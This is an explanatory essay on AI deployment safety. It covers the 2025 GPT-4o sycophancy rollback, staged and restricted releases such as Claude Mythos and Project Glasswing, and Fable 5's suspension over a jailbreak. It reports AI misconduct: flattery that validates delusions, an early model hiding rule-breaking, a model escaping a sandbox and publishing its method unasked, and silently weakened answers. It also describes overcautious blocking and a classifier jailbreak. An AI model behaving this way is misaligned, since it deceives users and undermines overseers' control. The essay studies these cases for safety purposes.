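When testing misses a fault, the developer can still limit how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users excessively. This did little harm in most conversations, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the update went out to the whole service within two days.

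Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as seeking human approval through flattering or agreeable answers instead of better ones. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost any idea users suggested and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, is the fullest account of what followed. It gives the company's early assessment that the new signal and several other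 changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.8. Training favours the honest answer as long as the thumbs signal has less than 60 percent of the main signal's weight. Two changes that each add 40 percentage points are harmless separately, but together they make training favour the flattering answer. Only a test that measured flattery in the combined model would show the problem.

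OpenAI tested the combined model, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. Its offline tests of things like mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch. They said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

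OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In hindsight the testers were right, but vague unease is easy to overrule, and a company that stopped a launch for every hunch would release very little. The flaw in the A/B test was more specific: it measured whether users liked being flattered, so a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy. However, the launch process did not include a check for it.

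The update then spread faster than anyone could judge it:

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

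Five days from start to finish is quick for a fault that every formal check had missed. Nearly all of the monitoring, however, came after the update had reached everyone, so it could shorten the fault's duration but not reduce the number of people exposed.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first post-mortem, blamed the fault on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testers' impressions more weight, try some models first on volunteers, and announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

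Some of these promises have visible results. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. In January 2026 it announced a change to GPT-5.2 Instant that only made the default tone more conversational. The promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence is more important, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the company applies it in private.

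### What a staged rollout can find

In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new model to a small group, watches for trouble and expands access only if the results are acceptable. The first group might be employees, volunteers, paying customers or a random 1 percent of users. The developer might monitor complaints, ratings, error rates and the results of automated searches for dangerous answers. Before starting, it should decide which results would prevent the next step, how long each step must last and who has the authority to stop the rollout. Otherwise the rollout tends to continue on schedule unless someone can prove something is wrong.

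By this standard, GPT-4o's one-day rollout was barely staged. But the A/B test was a real first stage, and the model passed it. A longer stage would have helped only if OpenAI had also watched different signals, or if the extra time had let the first users tire of the praise.

For faults that someone would recognise, the value of a stage depends on how rare they are. Suppose a model has a billion conversations a day at full release, and so 10 million a day at 1 percent. If a fault occurs at random in one conversation in N, the chance that it occurs at least once in n conversations is about 1 − e^(−n/N). The first day then looks like this:

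| The fault occurs once in | Chance of at least one case, 1 percent stage | Chance of at least one case, full release |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 conversations | almost certain (about 100 cases) | almost certain (about 10,000 cases) |
| 10 million | 63% | almost certain (about 100 cases) |
| 1 billion | 1% | 63% |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | about 10% |

Staging works very well for the fault in the first row. The company gets 100 examples on the first day, which is plenty to identify the problem, and spares its users the other 9,900. Staging is also reasonably good at finding a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, although a single case is easy to overlook. If monitoring catches only a tenth of the cases, the chance of finding this fault on the first day drops from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

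For the rarest fault, the 1 percent stage would have to last about 1,000 days to reach the same 63 percent chance of at least one case, and no company will wait that long. Suppose a company instead spends two days at 1 percent, two at 10 percent and two at 50 percent before opening the model to everyone. Over those six days, the chance of at least one case is about 11 percent, compared with 45 percent for an immediate full release. The reduction ends with the last stage, so the expected number of cases over a full year falls only from 36.5 to 36.0. If one case could be catastrophic, the staged rollout has postponed most of the risk without removing it.

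The delay is more useful if the company uses the time to look for the fault in other ways, such as red-teaming or reports from researchers, while few people have access. But a week without incident at 1 percent is very weak evidence that a fault this rare is absent, because there would be a 99.3 percent chance of such a week even if the fault were there.

The table also assumes that faults occur at random and are visible immediately, but slow harms fit neither assumption. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) describes three private lawsuits from October 2026, including two by people who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis over several months. Whether or not a court agrees, a stage that lasts a week would not reveal a harm that takes months to develop. Adding users does not help, because a million people who have each used a model for three days provide no example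 of what happens after ninety days.

A random 1 percent can also leave out rare kinds of use. If 50 organisations use a model to help run industrial equipment, the chance that a random 1 percent of customers includes none of them is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. The stage could then include millions of conversations but none of the kind in which a fault would be most dangerous. A developer can fix this by choosing some early users deliberately, if it knows which uses are dangerous. Attackers are harder to include, since they don't volunteer for a trial and may save a working jailbreak until more targets use the model.

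The first users are often not a random sample. When OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it included eligible paid plans and left out free and logged-out users. This limits exposure and is probably good for finding faults in professional work, but the company learns much less about how the model would affect someone like a lonely teenager with a free account.

### Rollback and other deployment corrections

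Since some faults will appear only after full release, a developer also needs a way to respond to them. An early general plan came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, adapted the methods that security teams use against hackers to models that turn out to be dangerous after launch. They list five kinds of correction:

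- restricting users, by banning some or by keeping access only for an approved list
- limiting how often people can use the model, or how many people and applications can use it
- removing abilities or features, for example by filtering outputs or making the model less autonomous
- forbidding certain uses, such as those where an error could kill someone
- shutting the model down, temporarily or for good

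A developer can combine these measures. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company keeps the model running for a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem. This takes the dangerous model off the general market without cutting off a hospital that relies on it.

The company has to do most of the work before an incident. O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the company decides what would trigger a correction, who can order one and what customers will use instead. They suggest giving more people the authority to order a stop, as Toyota did with a cord any worker could pull to halt the production line. Some corrections should be automatic, because a person would be too slow. The company has to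 choose the triggers carefully, because staff who see a hundred false alarms a week will start to ignore the alarms.

One of their scenarios has an automatic trigger that restricts a model when users mark more than 3 percent of its answers as unsatisfactory. That would catch a model that had started to answer the wrong questions. It would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, because users in the A/B test liked it and so had little reason to mark those answers as unsatisfactory.

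In April 2025 OpenAI first changed the system prompt, a fast but partial fix, and then restored the old model, a slower but complete one. OpenAI said the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. A day is acceptable for flattery but would be far too long for a fault like the one at Knight Capital, which did its damage in 45 minutes.

Rollback also cannot undo the effects of a model's past answers, such as a user quitting a job or stopping a medication on its advice. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. Once someone has circulated a pathogen design, containment has failed, and the company can only keep others from getting the same help. These measures don't work for a model whose weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

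A model gets harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. They expected companies to hesitate more once a shutdown would break customers' products and send those customers to a competitor. With GPT-4o, part of the obstacle was some users' emotional attachment to the model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. The protests were about a product decision, not an emergency, but they suggest that a sycophantic model can be unusually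 hard to withdraw, because its most attached users may be the ones it harms.

Companies have since adopted much of the toolbox. *Deployment Corrections* cites some early uses, such as OpenAI blocking access from Italy. For the preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI described a phased release with checks while the model writes, signals from users' accounts, different levels of access and continued monitoring. These correspond closely to the first three kinds of correction. Some of the pressure to use them has come from outside the company. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026) cites a report that the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the GPT-5.6 release over security concerns. But outsiders cannot learn from a list of safeguards which result would make the company stop, and that is what was missing in April 2025.

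### Mild for most users, extreme for a few

The same fault in the model can do much more harm to some users than to others. Someone who asks for comments on a poem loses little if the model calls it brilliant, but someone in a manic episode who asks whether to give away their savings could lose a great deal if the answer is yes. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns.

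The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which gives estimates of how many users might be vulnerable in this way. The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

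| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Small detection errors could also distort the estimates. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a share of 0.05 percent, most of the figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns of such false positives and says its numbers may change materially as its methods improve. The detector could also miss people who give no explicit sign, which would make the estimates too low.

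The October estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that any service with 800 million users will have many who experience them. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and some may get useful help from it. To find out whether the chatbot makes people worse, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and do not use it, or compare users before and after a change in the model. The April update made the second kind of comparison possible, but the estimates do not include one.

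The estimates do show how many people a careless answer could hurt, and why an ordinary A/B test would miss the harm. A test with 50,000 typical users would include about 35 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 75 with signs of suicidal planning. If the new model were bad for half of the 75, and they all gave it a thumbs-down, its approval rating would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Many might not object at all, since a person with a delusion may be grateful to a model that confirms it.

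A staged release can also miss this kind of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault pushes 1 in 10,000 of the people with signs of suicidal planning into an attempt they would not otherwise have made. At full release, that would be about 120 people a week. At a 1 percent stage it would be about one, and nobody could tell from the company's data that the model had contributed. The stage would protect the other 119 for a week, and then the company would expand the release with the fault still undetected.

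Most of these harms stop at one person or one family, unlike those of a pandemic or a power grid collapse. The total becomes large because a single fault reaches so many vulnerable people at once. A developer can therefore reduce the total by making the model safer for these people, even without knowing who they are. OpenAI says it did this with an update to GPT-5, working with more than 170 clinicians. In deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 92 percent of the new model's answers met the company's standard according to its automated grading, up from 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI estimates that substandard answers about mental health fell by 65 percent in real use.

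These are large improvements, though OpenAI both wrote the standard and measured the results. Clinicians who judged the answers found smaller gains over GPT-4o, with 39 percent fewer undesirable answers on mental health and 52 percent fewer on suicide and self-harm. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Even if the model answered badly for only 1 in 1,000 of the users who show signs of suicidal planning, that would still be 1,200 people a week.

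### The lawsuits

Courts are now considering whether ChatGPT has caused deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, argued that any harm resulted from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

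In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings about its behavior. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the two groups, describes those warnings as saying that the model was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The next month 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, demanding better safeguards against what they called sycophantic and delusional outputs. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that their letter referred to at least six deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part.

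In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users so that they would keep talking, and that it cut GPT-4o's safety testing to one week to launch a day before Google. It lists several people who died or suffered delusions after using GPT-4o, and says OpenAI has admitted that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote those words about the April 2025 update, which lasted five days, but the complaint applies them to GPT-4o in general. The update cannot explain at least one of the listed cases, because Adam Raine died before it came out.

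This mismatch weakens the complaint's use of the quotation. But if the plaintiffs are right, the version OpenAI restored on April 28 was also dangerous, and the rollback removed only the most noticeable part of the problem. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has denied that its products are connected to the harms Florida alleges.

Later that June, a coalition of 42 states served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers sycophancy, among other subjects, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports. The company said it was cooperating. In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or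 others. They want financial penalties and changes to the company's safety practices. Arkansas also wants limits on testing advanced AI and on developing self-improving models until there are more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, continues to improve them, and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, tested the teen version shortly before the suits and found that some of its protections did not work as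 intended.

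## Claude Mythos Preview: release to chosen organisations only

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Largely for this reason, Anthropic released it only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

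### What the tests showed

An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to cause harm, for example by taking control of a machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. The model could find complex flaws and combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

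One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) used an outdated version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had exploited flaws in that version only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, but it built exploits from others when the researchers removed those two. The results suggest that attackers with a similar model would try the same two flaws first, and that fixing them early would remove the attackers' best options.

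Outside testers gave Mythos a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack. The testers concluded that Mythos could attack small company networks by itself, at least where defences were weak. It failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). More computing time might have changed these results, since its performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

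Anthropic considered Mythos its best-behaved model by nearly every measure, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. Failures were becoming rarer, but each could do more harm. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In another test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox and notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

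Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds for stronger safeguards, did not require the company to withhold Mythos from general release. Anthropic chose to do so, and the policy alone would not guarantee the same decision for a similar model.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as searching their own code for flaws.

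Classifiers monitored the partners' use of the model and flagged requests that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm, as well as requests that could serve either attack or defence. They did not block anything, because blocking would have interfered with legitimate security work. If a partner's employee had misused the model, Anthropic would have had to notice the alert and act in time to stop them.

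On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible if a few extreme events account for most of the risk.

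Restricted access has since become permanent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor available only to vetted organisations, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards, as part of the line that includes Claude Fable 5.

### How this differs from a staged rollout

Unlike a staged rollout, which limits the number of users only for a while, a restricted release limits who has the model and sets no date for wider access. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 would use a model like Mythos for a serious attack. A first stage of 5 million users would include about 50 such people, and any of them could do great damage before the company noticed. If 50 organisations each give access to 100 employees, the expected number of attackers is 0.05, even if vetting has no effect. Restricting access also reduces the severity of harm, because the partners can still make mistakes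 with the model but have little reason to attack a hospital or a power grid.

Releasing the model only to chosen organisations also gives them time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Attackers then cannot exploit those flaws, so their attacks do less damage. This works only if the head start is long enough, users install the fixes, and the model does not leak in the meantime.

### A head start of about three months

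In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Later that month, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building. OpenAI released the model to the public 93 days after the Mythos announcement.

The software industry's convention is to allow 90 days to fix a newly discovered flaw before publishing the details, so the head start was about long enough for one round of repairs. The head start may have been longer than it looks, since two models with similar scores on one benchmark are not necessarily equally dangerous. Sol also came with safeguards, and in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software behind Google's browser, it did not build a complete exploit by itself.

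Defenders found flaws quickly in that time. In May, an initial update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

The figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, are more complete. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard, which showed the following on November 2:

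| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

These include discoveries by other Claude models and flaws of every severity. Nearly two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some are probably false alarms.

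Maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the reported flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 fixes on the same dashboard about two months earlier. Between the two dates, Anthropic added about 11,800 candidates and maintainers fixed 208 flaws. At that pace, clearing the existing reports would take more than three years. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

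A patch also protects people only after they install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who is slow to update may therefore be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

These counts don't measure how much of the risk remains. If a few flaws in very widely used software could cause most of the harm, 629 repairs might remove most of the risk or hardly any, depending on which flaws they fixed. Anthropic prioritises serious flaws, but Claude seems to overrate severity. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

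### The leak on launch day

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group gained unauthorised access to the model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. Anthropic found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

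David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to the model. He also concluded that China must have breached it, but that is speculation.

If each organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools. The restriction therefore gets weaker as more of the defenders who need the model get access to it.

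A leaked login is much less serious than leaked weights, the numbers that make up the model, because Anthropic can close an account but could not recall copies of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days into its staged release in 2022.

### GPT-2 as a precedent

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the first. Anyone could download each published version, so the stages limited the size of the model rather than the number of users. Four research institutions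 received early access to the larger versions, including Cornell University, which studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute, which studied how extremists might use the model.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but very little action, mostly among people with limited technical skill. This was reassuring about amateurs, but they acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

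Meanwhile, students at two universities replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. Withholding a model only helps until others catch up, which took a matter of months in both cases.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI and Anthropic had quite different reasons for caution. OpenAI did not know in 2019 what effect GPT-2 would have, while Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and had already seen Mythos build working exploits. GPT-2's proving harmless is therefore weak evidence about the danger of Mythos.

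### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited release on June 26, at the US government's request. About 20 organisations reportedly had access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) called the release the first American frontier launch under a government-managed access list. A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies decide when to release a model and need no permission. The general release followed on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

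| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the restriction | Anthropic | US government |
| Organisations with access | about 50, later about 200 | reportedly about 20 |
| Permitted use | cybersecurity only | normal work, within OpenAI's safeguards |
| What classifiers did | flagged suspicious use | could also withhold answers |
| Plan for general release | none for this model | within weeks |

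The two releases served different purposes, though they look similar. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, which left almost no time for repairs, since maintainers take about two weeks on average to fix one serious flaw that Mythos finds. The preview let OpenAI test its safeguards, including whether they blocked too much legitimate work. OpenAI depended on those safeguards after July 9 because it no longer chose the users individually. The preview was closer to the first step of a staged rollout, with hand-picked users.

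OpenAI also had less reason to restrict Sol, which it assessed as below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety policy.

### Arguments for wider release

Outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's case on trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and that maintainers had fixed almost nothing. OpenAI's Sam Altman, a competitor, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

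Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. In the meantime it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but changes if anyone alters a word. When Anthropic later releases the details, outsiders can use the hash to check that nobody rewrote the finding, though it can't show whether the flaw was serious. Garrity also found that the dashboard and the ledger of hashes showed different numbers of fixes, 421 and 202 respectively.

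Results from other organisations are more convincing than Anthropic's own totals. According to Anthropic's May update, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Mozilla's 271 repairs are also hard to explain as marketing, so the danger was probably real.

Restricted release also favours the companies given access. Google and JPMorganChase could use Mythos months before most of their competitors, and Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller companies hardest. Repairs to shared software such as Linux or a browser protect everyone who uses it, but not the code a small firm writes for itself.

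Government involvement raises a further problem. Critics of the GPT-5.6 process told Fortune that it resembled a licensing system with no published criteria or right of appeal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. That would be fairer than leaving the choice to a developer or to officials deciding in private, though the board would still have to exclude most people.

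Delaying a release can put people at risk. OpenAI argued that the government's process kept the best tools from defenders who needed them. A hospital outside Glasswing could not check its systems with Mythos, while a criminal might get a comparable model elsewhere. But releasing Mythos to everyone at once would probably have helped attackers more than defenders at first, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders need weeks to repair and update their systems. Excluded defenders also had other tools. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The case for excluding defenders weakens as attackers gain access to similar models.

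Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, prefers to release everything, let the public find the real problems and then fix them. This approach makes sense for faults that a company can correct in time, and the GPT-4o update showed that ordinary use reveals faults that tests miss. With Mythos, however, there were too few people to fix the flaws already found. More people searching would have added to a backlog of thousands, and some searchers would have kept their findings to themselves.

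## Claude Fable 5: general release, suspension and return

On June 9, 2026, two months after restricting Mythos Preview to chosen organisations, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards were meant to prevent users from accessing its most dangerous hacking and biology skills. Anthropic also gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government intervened over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched both models off.

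### From launch to suspension in three days

When the safeguards flagged a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In its launch post, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes stop harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported a further restriction, under which Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers in an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic without telling the user. Hiding a restriction makes it harder for an attacker to know whether an attempt has worked, but honest users also get bad answers that they have no reason to distrust.

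Within days, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer that day.

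On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The government's letter did not explain the security concern, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then received only verbal evidence. In CNAS's account, the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. If so, the government objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the jailbreak.

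Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but said it knew very little about the specifics.

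The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's best evidence, because a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot to lose. A demonstration also gives only a lower limit on what a technique can do, because a more skilled team might find hard flaws with a technique that another team used to find easy ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. It reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order from the same department, unless officials worried more about one known weakness in the safeguards than about their average strength.

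### Layers of safeguards

Anthropic does not expect any single safeguard to stop every attack. It relies on several, an approach that engineers call defence in depth:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- Classifiers read the request, and then the answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway.
- Account checks determine who may use a model with fewer restrictions. Under a plan from May 2025, Anthropic vets these users by hand, looking at whether the organisation is legitimate and how well it protects information.
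- Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, although the rule is unpopular with some of them.
- Rewards encourage outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic runs bug bounties through the platform HackerOne, including one for weaknesses in its classifiers, and after the suspension it opened a programme there for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

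The classifiers must separate harmful requests from legitimate ones in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much the same work. In a post about the safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as building exploits. They should allow clearly benign work, such as debugging. Anthropic would also prefer to allow low-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, but blocks a large share of it as a safety margin.

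With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind. The margin therefore makes the typical jailbreak less severe but causes more false alarms. It does not help against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

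Monitoring can also use evidence that no single message contains. The National (2026) reports that Anthropic banned accounts over biological research it found suspicious, partly because of the institution associated with a grant. The same question about a pathogen could come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and a classifier given only the question cannot distinguish between them.

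### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attempt must get past three layers, and each misses 1 attempt in 100. If the layers fail independently, the rates multiply and 1 attempt in a million gets through all three.

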